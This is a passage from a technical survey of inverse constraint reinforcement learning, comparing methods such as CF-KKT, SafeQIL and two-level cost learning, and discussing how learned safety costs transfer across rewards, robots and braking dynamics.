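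The proof assumes that the expert is optimal overall, that the model of the dynamics is exact and that the learner knows the true value of continuing safely. It also assumes that outcomes are not random, since a lucky result could outperform the expert without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly. Their estimate of future reward comes from the experts' returns, so it has to extrapolate when noise takes the robot away from the experts' trajectories.

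Robot commands lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so over 60% of noisy commands end up at one of the two limits. The selection still worked well. When Zhang and colleagues checked the selected versions against the hidden constraints, 92–100% contained a real violation, depending on the robot.

The proof guarantees only that at least one of the 24 steps is a violation, but training raises the average cost of the whole stretch. On the one-legged hopper, a quarter of the states in the selected stretches were safe. On the half-cheetah, the robot was within the position limit at the first step of every selected stretch but past it by the last step in 83% of them, because a changed action takes time to move the robot.

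The conditions on the demonstrations counteract this tendency to forbid too much. When Zhang and colleagues trained the cost only on the imagined violations, it rejected every step in the second dataset on all five robots. A half-cheetah trained with that cost hardly did anything, so it broke no rules and earned a reward of −3. With only the KKT-like conditions, the cost was too permissive on four of the five robots. The full method's share of permitted steps was off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the imagined violations alone and 23 for the conditions alone.

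These conditions simplify the full set, which links each time step to the next. Training with the full set produced infinite or undefined values on two robots, so Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to one transition at a time.

### How well the imagined violations work

The first tests used four small mazes. CF-KKT received about 30,000 expert steps, and the competing cost learners received another 7,000 from a dataset that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by the overlap (intersection over union) of the learned and true forbidden regions. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425.

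For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest cost were marked as unsafe before scoring. This makes costs on different scales comparable, but a method that would forbid half the maze loses no points for doing so. The score therefore measures whether the highest costs are in the right places, not whether the method correctly separates safe positions from unsafe ones. It also depends on the size of the true unsafe region. If that region covered 10% of a maze, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.67.

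A planner then used the learned costs to steer towards a goal. With CF-KKT, it spent 4–9% of its time steps inside the true forbidden regions, depending on the maze, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. A planner that knew the true regions still spent up to 6% there, because its controller cut across corners.

The next test used the five robots. The table gives the violations per 1,000 steps, averaged over ten training runs, and shows how much of the second dataset the learned cost permitted.

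| Robot and hidden constraint | Steps truly safe | Steps CF-KKT permits | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 68% | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 53% | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 24% | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 36% | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 20% | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

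CF-KKT had fewer violations on every robot, although the small difference on the half-cheetah could be due to chance. The walker still broke its speed limit on 7% of steps. Rewards rose slightly on the hopper and the ant with limited joint speeds, but fell on the other three robots. On the ant with limited forward speed, the average reward dropped from 1,257 to 1,130.

The learned cost was too strict on all five robots, and even a cost that permits roughly the right amount can permit the wrong steps. On the hopper and the ant with limited joint speeds, a randomly chosen unsafe step had a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one only 60% and 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Violations still fell a lot on both robots, so a fairly safe policy is weak evidence of an accurate cost.

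CF-KKT needs less data only for learning the cost. To obtain the robots' policies, Zhang and colleagues still trained on the second dataset, after removing the steps that the cost marked as unsafe. They did this to match the procedure for ICSDICE, so the robot tests do not show that a safe policy can be learned from safe recordings alone. In the mazes, the planner needed no such data.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the learner the form of the constraint and a single expert recording, its estimates were exact for a quadcopter and close for a swimmer. For the ant, it estimated a position limit of −2.05 instead of −3. The fitted limit has to permit every demonstrated state, so the ant in that recording can never have gone past −2.05. Zhang and colleagues found that the ant's demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well than the others. The learner seems to have treated the furthest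 point the ant reached as the limit, and so forbade safe positions between −3 and −2.05. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint, estimated a limit of −3.99, which is too permissive.

CF-KKT also needs the exact reward, including its slopes. When a neural network approximated the reward, violations on the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the true slopes as well reduced them to 67, but this requires knowing the true reward.

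### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

Papadopoulos and Vouros give up on inferring the cost and teach the policy to be cautious wherever the demonstrations offer no guidance. Their method, SafeQIL, changes the Q-values, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect after taking an action. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. Roughly, each step then counts as

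φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

With a task reward of 1, a step is worth 0.89 in a very familiar state (φ = 0.9), 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. An agent that has left familiar states can still earn a high Q-value by returning to them, so it learns to recover.

SafeQIL also discourages the Q-value in an unfamiliar state from exceeding an estimate taken from the closest demonstrated state. Without this cap, a shortcut across unknown ground could look attractive just because nobody has tried it. (The printed formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it presumably means the lowest cosine distance.)

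SafeQIL penalises some safe states only because they are unfamiliar, which is overfitting by Baert and colleagues' definition. It also doesn't prevent unsafe behaviour during training, because the agent learns by acting in the environment. Even the finished policies broke the constraints.

The tests used the four tasks from the previous section, each with 40 human demonstrations. The table gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost per episode. The unconstrained agent uses soft actor-critic, the RL algorithm that SafeQIL builds on.

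| Task | Human | Unconstrained | Variational ICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 11.4; 0 | 27.5; 49 | 21.9; 63 | 5.3; 34 |
| Staying within a boundary | 24.3; 0 | 58.8; 392 | 26.3; 5 | 27.1; 29 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1; 0 | 19.5; 299 | −14.1; 35 | −3.8; 70 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5; 0 | 1.5; 245 | −9.1; 56 | −0.6; 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30–92% compared with the unconstrained agent. On the obstacle course, it was much safer than the variational method but earned less than half the human's reward. On the last two tasks, its reward was negative, so it had largely stopped doing them. The human demonstrators earned good rewards with no safety cost, so the constraints don't require such caution.

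The benefit of capping Q-values is also unclear. On the obstacle course, removing the cap lowered the average safety cost from 34 to 29, but results varied much more between the three training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros take that variation as evidence that the cap makes learning more consistent, but three runs are too few to be confident of this.

SafeQIL's balance between reward and safety on the obstacle course worsened as Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to 80, 160 and 320. The methods that infer a constraint generally got worse too. In Scobee and Sastry's grids, by contrast, every simulated expert followed the same model, and more demonstrations improved the results. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that their human demonstrator's driving style drifted over several days of recording, so the larger datasets contained conflicting actions for similar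 states. They suggest giving the policy a memory of its recent steps so that it can tell the styles apart.

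## Why learn a separate cost instead of a single reward?

An agent trained on the penalised reward r − λc receives one number at each step and doesn't need separate values for the goal and the safety rule. Ordinary IRL already learns rewards from demonstrations, so it could learn the combined reward directly, or keep the known reward and learn only a correction to add to it. Either way, training would no longer require adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

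### Removing the multiplier

Kim and colleagues write ICRL as three nested problems. With J(π, f) for the expected total of f under policy π, the learner solves

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The innermost problem finds the best policy for the penalised reward. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the expert's penalised reward minus the best policy's is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the expert's policy is also optimal.

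Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the middle problem is redundant if the allowed costs form a convex cone, which here means that any positive multiple of an allowed cost is also allowed. Fixing λ at 1 cannot raise the maximum, because 1 is one of the values λ could take anyway. It cannot lower the maximum either, because the product λc is itself an allowed cost. This leaves two levels:

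max over c, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

This is IRL with part of the reward already known. The condition excludes costs from a network whose output is limited to values between 0 and 1. In the three-by-five grid, for example, the penalty on the bottom dangerous cell must exceed 6, which such a network can reach only with a multiplier. MCE-ICRL already has the two-level form because it absorbs the multiplier into the cost.

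With this simplification, Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantees no longer apply, because they require a bounded set of costs and a convex cone is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues argue that large neural networks often fail to meet the conditions for those guarantees anyway.

### How well the simpler version works

The basic version of the method clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. Clipping can stop a network from learning, because the gradient is zero outside the limits. The full version therefore uses an output that shrinks negative values instead of clipping them, and adds a penalty on the squared cost of the experts' own steps. Those steps should have zero cost if the experts are safe, while the cost elsewhere can grow as large as necessary.

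Two further changes help the policy keep up with a cost that changes throughout training. Separate networks estimate future reward and future cost, so a change in the cost doesn't disturb what the reward network has learned. The method also periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator, because networks can become slow to adapt after long training.

Hugessen and colleagues compared both versions with Anwar and colleagues' method and an adversarial baseline on the benchmark's five robots, with five training runs each. They used four summary statistics for the violation rate and four for the reward earned before the first violation. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than Anwar and colleagues' method on three of the four statistics, but its gain in reward was not always significant. The full version had significantly higher reward on all four statistics and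 a significantly lower violation rate on three.

Most of the improvement over the basic version came from replacing clipping with the squared penalty. Separate estimators and resets helped slightly in combination but not on their own.

Hugessen and colleagues also repeated the benchmark's half-cheetah test with unsafe demonstrations, where Anwar and colleagues' three-level method had performed best. Both their full version and the three-level method kept violations near zero. The full version's average reward was higher, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations contained a violation, the lowest of the three shares tested.

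They also present the method as easier to tune. They adjusted only the cost network's learning rate, choosing between two values for each robot. Results still varied widely between runs, and the confidence intervals for both reward and violations overlapped with those of the three-level method on two of the five robots.

The comparison also changed more than the number of levels, since the new method trained its policies with soft actor-critic and the older ones used PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried soft actor-critic with the three-level method too, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently. They did not use the techniques that Kim and colleagues had used to stabilise a similar method, such as mixing in direct imitation. The results show that two levels can compete with three, but the new method's advantage may come from the other changes.

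A follow-up experiment, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, compares learning a correction with learning the whole reward. A small simulated car earned reward for speed and learned a correction for staying in its lane from an automatic driver's demonstrations. On a large loop, it spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as a car trained on speed alone. Two other cars, one that learned its whole reward from the demonstrations and one with a hand-designed reward, stayed in lane better than the car with the learned correction but hardly moved. These results suggest that if part of the reward is easy to write down, it is better to keep that part and learn only the rest, but they come from three training runs.

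### A penalty can be outbid

An agent that matches the expert on the original task may not match it when the rewards change. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give an example with two routes. The risky route earns 10 and the safe one earns 9, but the expert takes the safe one. A ban on the risky route explains this, and so does a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. If the safe route's reward drops to 9 − 2η in a new task, an agent with the penalty would take the risky route, which is still worth 9 − η after the penalty, but an agent with the ban would not.

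| Task | Safe route | Risky route after the penalty | Choice with a penalty | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 − η | safe | safe |
| New | 9 − 2η | 9 − η | risky | safe |

The demonstrations show only that the penalty must be greater than 1. A larger penalty would still have worked after this change, but any fixed penalty fails once the risky route's advantage exceeds it.

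The same thing can happen on the three-by-five grid, where the learned penalties on the three dangerous cells were 9, 6 and 3. Suppose each step has a reward of −2 instead of −1, while the step onto the goal still has a reward of 1. The expert's route is then worth −13, but the bottom route is worth −1 − 9 = −10, so the agent goes through a dangerous cell.

However, the learned costs are still usable. If we multiply all three by a new λ, the expert's route becomes the best again when λ exceeds 4/3. An agent that treats the costs as a constraint would make this adjustment during training. Hugessen and colleagues recommend training with two levels, then using the learned function as a constraint in the new task and fitting a new multiplier. They therefore think the simpler training transfers just as well.

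Liu and colleagues are less sure, because extracting the cost from a combined reward requires the original multiplier, and finding that could be as hard as solving the constrained problem. This difficulty matters less if the task reward is known, because subtracting it leaves λc, the cost times the multiplier. With a budget of zero, the scale doesn't matter, because a cost of zero stays zero when multiplied.

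With a soft constraint, we also have to multiply the budget by λ. If the constraint affects the expert's behaviour, the expert uses the whole budget, so we can estimate the scaled budget from the expert's average learned cost. For example, if the learned cost is four times the true cost and the true budget is 3, the expert's average learned cost will be 12. But this works only if the learned function is a multiple of the true cost, which the demonstrations rarely guarantee.

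Errors in the cost also do more harm under a ban than under a penalty. If the learner wrongly bans the fifth row of the grid, the agent will avoid that row whatever the reward, even when every other route is blocked. A small mistaken penalty would only make the row somewhat less attractive.

### Sample bounds and transfer tests

Yue and colleagues formally compared the two approaches in 2025. They call a method inverse reward correction if it learns a term Δr and trains the agent on r + Δr. This term only has to make the expert's actions optimal. An ICRL learner also has to estimate which other actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, since those are the actions that need a cost.

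This extra step increases the number of samples in their bounds. With S states, A actions and a target error ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds grow as

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for a reward correction, and SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for a separate cost

The second is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound for a separate cost, from Yue and colleagues' 2024 paper, grows further if some forbidden action is only slightly better than the expert's.

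Both are upper limits, so they don't prove that ICRL needs more samples. They also assume that the learner can ask about any state and action and find out what the expert would do there. Few people could answer such questions about thousands of traffic situations.

The results on safety favour the separate cost. Yue and colleagues prove that, under a hard constraint, the learned cost keeps the agent away from every forbidden state-action pair that is tempting in both the old task and the new one, meaning that the action would bring more reward than the expert's. The guarantee doesn't cover dangers that offered no extra reward in the original task, and it would also hold for the trivial solution.

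For reward corrections, they derive conditions under which a transferred correction leads to an unsafe choice. In their numerical example, an agent can go up through a forbidden cell or take a detour to the right, and the goal is worth 10. At the deciding cell, going up is worth 4.9 and going right 2.4. A correction of −3 lowers the value of going up to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 and some moves on the map are random. Going up is now worth 6.8 after the correction and going right 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. It would do so even without the randomness, because doubling the goal's reward raises the value of the detour to only 4.8.

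Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7×7 grids. The reward correction learned faster in the original grids. They then raised the goal's reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random action from 5% to 10%. Agents with the transferred correction entered forbidden cells, while the costs of agents with a separate cost function fell to zero. Results were similar for the half-cheetah after a 10% increase in reward and added sensor noise. Both tests used three training runs.

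With soft constraints, the separate cost no longer guarantees safety, but changes in reward still don't weaken it. On one grid, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction kept the agent within budget only up to 1.4, while the separate cost did so at every level.

However, these experiments fitted a new multiplier for the separate cost and kept the correction fixed. They show that a fixed penalty transfers badly, as the two-route example would lead us to expect, but they don't test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to reuse the correction as a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues didn't test it on new tasks either. The proposal also needs a correction that only penalises. Yue and colleagues allow corrections of either sign, and their published maps show values from roughly −0.4 to 0.2. A learner could use positive values to reward the expert's route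 instead of penalising the danger, and such a correction would be useless as a safety cost.

### The adversarial baseline

The adversarial method in the earlier comparisons also puts the constraint into the reward. It adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. Its output φ estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert, and the policy trains on the reward r + log φ.

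When the expert and the policy contribute equal amounts of data, the ideal score φ for a pair is the expert's share of all visits to it. A pair that only the expert visits scores 1 and has no penalty, while one that only the policy visits scores close to 0 and has a large penalty. If both visit a pair equally often, φ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69.

The baseline's penalty has a fixed weight, which probably explains why it earns high reward but often breaks the rule on Baert and colleagues' grid. Breaking the rule can earn more reward than the penalty takes away, and the baseline has no multiplier that would increase the penalty in response.

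The score also changes with the policy. Suppose that φ depends only on the cell the agent is leaving, and that the policy on our three-by-five grid has just learned to copy the expert. Each of the expert's eight steps now has a penalty of 0.69, so the route's value falls from −6 to −11.5. The dangerous bottom route has only two steps. Even if the discriminator gives its middle cell a score of 0.01, the route is worth −0.69 − 4.61 = −5.3, so maximizing the reward favors going back to it. The score would have to be below about 1 in 52,000 for the expert's route to be worth more.

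The fixed weight can also make an agent too cautious when the task reward is small compared with log φ, because the agent then gains more from resembling the expert than from doing the task. This may explain why the same baseline had few violations but low rewards on the benchmark's motorway.

### When the reward is also unknown

All of these comparisons assume that the task reward is known. If it isn't, the learner can move value between the reward r and the cost c. For any function b with 0 ≤ b ≤ c, a reward of r − b with a cost of c − b gives the same combined reward as r with c, so an agent trained on the combination behaves identically.

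Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows the safety cost and infers the reward, which is the reverse of the usual ICRL problem. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, but may take the second at most 75% of the time. The expert follows the maximum entropy model, so without the limit it would choose the second action 88% of the time; the limit lowers this to 75%.

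Ordinary IRL fits the 75% with a reward difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of the true difference of 2. The learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly until someone removes the limit. The expert then moves to 88%, while the learner stays at 75%. Knowing about the limit isn't enough to find the true difference, because any value of at least 1.10 would lead to the same demonstrations under the limit.

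The example also shows that a constrained problem is not always equivalent to an ordinary one with a penalty. Without the entropy term, the right multiplier is 2, which makes both actions worth zero. Every policy is then optimal under the penalised reward, including one that always takes the second action and so breaks the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two problems have the same solution if the objective includes a term, such as entropy, that makes the best policy unique.

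Even without constraints, demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. A learner can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This is called potential shaping, and it never changes which policy is best. A constraint that limits the expert's behaviour adds a second source of ambiguity, as in the two-action example.

To get a unique answer, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that no such sum can equal potential shaping, the safety cost or a mixture of the two. A driving reward based only on progress might meet this condition. If the reward could also depend on tailgating, which the cost counts, the learner couldn't tell whether the driver dislikes tailgating or is following a rule against it. When the cost is unknown too, the learner also needs limits on what the cost can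 depend on.

Another solution is to observe people where the constraint is absent. Scobee and Sastry did this when they learned a reward from walks through an empty room before adding the obstacle. This isn't possible for most traffic rules, since nobody can record the same drivers on a road without those rules. Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by never separating the reward from the cost, but their agent has to stay within combinations of demonstrated behaviour.

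### Choosing between them

A combined reward is reasonable for an agent that will repeat the demonstrated task under the same conditions. If the combined reward has no further use, one can imitate the expert directly instead of learning it. Papadopoulos and Vouros did this in 2025 by maximising the task reward while keeping the policy's actions close to the expert's.

If the task reward is known and likely to change, storing the learned cost separately and fitting a new multiplier for each task is safer. Two-level training may still be an easier way to learn the cost, as long as the cost can never be negative. A rule against hitting pedestrians should then have a budget of zero, or as close to zero as the network allows. A fixed penalty suits preferences that people trade against other goals, such as leaving a comfortable gap when they aren't in a hurry.

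## Does a learned cost hold for new agents, tasks and dynamics?

Overfitting that is hidden on the expert's own task can show up when a robot with a different body, a different goal or weaker brakes uses the learned cost, because that robot may need to go where the expert never went. Transfer is therefore the strictest test of overfitting. It is also a major reason to learn a cost, since a rule such as a speed limit applies to every vehicle on the road, and one set of recordings should ideally be enough for all of them.

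### From an ant to other robots

Anwar and colleagues designed the standard transfer test. They learned a cost from the simulated ant, which may not go below x = −3, and used it to train two other robots with the same forbidden region. One is the ant with two of its legs disabled. The other is a simple point robot with a different goal, earning reward for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10. About 40% of that circle lies inside the forbidden region, so the new goal conflicts with the rule.

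Both new robots reached expert-level performance with the cost from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the costs from the plain classifier and the adversarial baseline, they never broke the rule but earned even less reward than a robot trained with no constraint, which earned little because the test ended an episode at the first violation.

Baert and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs per method instead of five. Their cost did only slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' but far better than the variational one. It also beat the adversarial cost, which this time led to more violations as well as less reward. The adversarial cost was too restrictive in one paper and allowed violations in the other, so the test shows that it transfers badly but not why.

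The point robot's test is also easier than it looks. A point has no legs and can't supply most of the ant's state variables, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the cost using only the ant's x and y coordinates. This ruled out any cost that depends on how the ant holds its legs, which is one of the likelier ways to overfit. The broken ant is the better test of what the network learned because it can use the full cost.

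Neither test changes what is dangerous. A slow robot can walk up to an invisible line and stop, whatever its body, but a car heading for a wall has to start braking well before it gets there.

### The point of no return

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so at 5 m/s² it needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver therefore never gets closer than 40 metres to the wall at that speed, even though a car at 39 metres hasn't crashed yet. Someone who sees only recordings of the driver can't tell whether the driver is avoiding the wall or the 40 metres in front of it.

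Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this holds in general. The failure set contains the states where the accident has already happened. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which no action can prevent an accident under the worst possible disturbance. For the car, the failure set is the wall, and the tube also includes every combination of speed and distance from which the car can no longer stop in time.

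Their first result is that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the tube have the same best policies. A policy that entered the tube would end in failure, so a safe policy never enters it. The tube also contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube is safe. Flawless demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two sets the expert is avoiding, however many there are.

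The second result concerns what the learner finds. Qadri and colleagues analyse one round of cost learning, in which a policy trained with no constraint meets an ideal classifier. The classifier gives each state the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_π(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the policy and the expert visit s. If the policy goes there twice as often as the expert, the cost is about 0.69. If the expert never goes there, the cost is infinite. Both agents maximise entropy as well as reward, so the policy visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The cost is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

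This is the trivial solution, and it gives the right answer here only because the expert in the theorem eventually visits every safe state. Real demonstrations miss some safe states, and the learner will add those states to the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest pooling demonstrations from several tasks, as Kim and colleagues do.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that has to get past a round obstacle while disturbances push it around. One version of the car could change its speed and heading quickly, and the other had less than half that control. Each version supplied demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million cells. The tube and the learned constraint were both close to the obstacle for the agile car and larger for the sluggish one.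 The evidence that the constraint matches the tube is mostly visual, because the published accuracy scores, according to their caption, compare the constraint with the obstacle, not the tube.

The agile car also helps explain why earlier work missed the distinction. Most test robots can stop or turn almost at once, so their tubes are barely larger than their failure sets.

### Giving the zone to another car

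The tube depends on how hard the car can brake. A car that decelerates at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a zone learned from the car with stronger brakes is 40 metres too short. If the weaker car brakes only when it reaches the edge of that zone, it will hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

Training a new policy with the same cost instead gives the correct braking point of 80 metres. The learned zone covers all speeds, so the weaker car has to stay out of it until it stops. If it starts braking at 79 metres, it enters the zone in the last metre, still moving at about 3 m/s, so it has to start at 80 metres.

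| Brakes of the demonstrator | Brakes of the new car | Learned zone at 20 m/s | Distance the new car needs | New policy starts braking at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 40 m | 80 m | 80 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 80 m | 40 m | 80 m |

In the second row, the car is safe but brakes twice as early as it has to. If a task starts the car at 60 metres and 20 m/s, it is already inside the forbidden zone, so no policy satisfies the constraint, even though the car could easily stop.

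Qadri and colleagues reach similar conclusions by argument, without training transferred policies. They agree that a cost learned from a fully agile system works for a less agile one, and that the reverse makes the new policy too cautious. They also expect too much caution when a cost moves from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one, but their assumptions seem to rule this out. The sluggish system's tube contains the moderately agile system's tube, so any policy that keeps the sluggish system safe already avoids both tubes.

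The standard transfer test applies a cost learned on the healthy ant to the broken one, which is presumably less agile, so it tests the easier direction. Transferring a cost from the broken ant to the healthy one would be more informative.

As one remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only what all of them forbid. With our two cars, the overlap of the 40-metre and 80-metre zones is the 40-metre zone, so adding cars with worse brakes doesn't shrink it. The overlap shrinks towards the wall only if one system is very agile, or if the systems are good at different things, such as one at braking and another at swerving. Another option is to base the cost on features that don't depend on the dynamics. For the car, "distance to the wall minus braking distance" would adjust to any brakes, but someone has to think of that feature first.

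### A safety filter from the learned zone

Learning the tube is an advantage if the machine's dynamics will stay the same. An engineer who knows only where the wall is still has to work out where braking must begin, and the usual grid methods for this quickly become impractical as state variables are added. At the resolution Qadri and colleagues used, a drone with six state variables would need 6.4 × 10¹³ cells. The tube also reduces the training a policy needs, because the policy doesn't have to learn which states lead to a crash.

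Yang and Sibai put this to use in October 2025, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. A control barrier function B(x) is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. A controller stays safe if it always satisfies

dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, B may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. A safety filter takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that satisfies this condition.

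For the car with good brakes, we can take B to be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 80 metres from the wall. It requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 60 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres.

Yang and Sibai train a neural network to supply B when nobody has specified the danger. In place of a reward, they use a reference controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety:

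1. Run the reference controller in simulation and label each state as safe or unsafe with the current learned constraint, which starts at zero.
2. Train the barrier function on those labels.
3. Run the reference controller again with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Train the constraint to distinguish these filtered runs from the expert's, then return to the first step.

The table gives the collision rate followed by the share of runs that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The last column uses the true safety labels.

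| Task | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot passing an obstacle | 0%; 10% | 0%; 81% | 0%; 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5%; 95% | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Car at a fixed speed | 69%; 6% | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75%; 0% | 17%; 77% | 1.5%; 98% |

On the first three tasks, the learned constraint was nearly as good as the true labels. The quadrotor still hit the ground in one in six runs. Some of these collisions were due to a shortcut that trains the barrier function only once, at the end. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer and the collision rate fell to 9%.

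The method also overfits: the simple robot's demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle, so the learned constraint marked open space far from it as unsafe. The choice of experts favored the method, because for the simple robot and the pendulum, the expert was the same reference controller with a correct filter added. Yang and Sibai warn that if an expert departs from the reference controller for a reason other than safety, the constraint will forbid too much.

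Results depend heavily on the threshold at which a state counts as unsafe, and this threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it on validation data, but that involves measuring collisions, which requires knowing what counts as a collision. The filter also uses the machine's equations of motion directly, so a car with different brakes needs a new filter.

### What can be proved

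Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the clearest account of when a reward learned under one set of dynamics will work under another. Their results need some adapting to apply to safety costs.

The main obstacle is potential shaping, which does not affect behaviour until the dynamics change. Suppose a learned reward gives −9 for the action that enters a room and +10 for leaving it on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 9 on entry, so the two cancel and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the room. If the building changes so that the same action leads to a different room, the agent still receives the −9 but never the +10, and a harmless action now has a large penalty.

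Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work for all dynamics near the original, and for every safety budget, only if the demonstrations determine it up to an added constant. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, demonstrations can't do this in any task with more than one state, because shaping allows a free choice of number for each state. Restricting the reward to suitable features, as in the previous section, solves the problem. When the dynamics are known, comparing the ranks of a few matrices shows whether the features are suitable.

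Learning a reward can take many demonstrations even if the reward only has to work in the original setting. With ten features no larger than 1, an average error of 0.1 per step, 95% confidence and γ = 0.9, their bound comes to about 19,200 demonstrations of 42 steps each.

When a learner knows the reward r and trains on r − c, the theorem applies to r − c as a whole. Since r is known, the demonstrations must determine the penalty c up to a constant. The theorem covers the previous section's two-level methods when they reuse the penalty unchanged. It doesn't cover outright bans, because the proof needs an expert who takes every action with nonzero probability.

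A learner that produces a separate cost must also get its zero point right if that cost is constrained by a fixed budget. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step adds 1 to every policy's total cost, which can push all of them over the budget. The same constant in a penalty wouldn't change how policies rank, because it would lower every policy's return equally.

Yue and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for hard constraints, but it covers only actions that were already forbidden in the original setting. It doesn't cover the car with bad brakes driving on at 20 m/s from 60 metres, because that was allowed for the car with good brakes.

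Yue and colleagues also bound how much a policy can lose in the new setting. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and with an angle that measures how different the two sets of dynamics are. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both settings, as it would be for a fixed wall. It also assumes that every policy visits each safe state with some minimum probability, which is hard to meet outside small grids.

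When the task reward is also unknown, the learner has to determine which part of the behaviour will carry over to new scenarios. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) splits an overall reward into a task reward and a remainder, which serves as a soft constraint in new scenarios. Since many splits fit the same demonstrations, the result depends on the rule for choosing one.

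### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave the reward ambiguous, demonstrations under another can resolve the ambiguity. In the building example, if an expert uses the same action after the change, that action never carried a penalty of 9. Earlier work proved that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), published in November, studies which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a driving simulator can easily switch from a dry road to an icy one, but a skilled driver has to record every run.

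Villin and colleagues' method first goes through the available dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that after the first phase this rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the method collects from it.

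On 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary cell is better than another.

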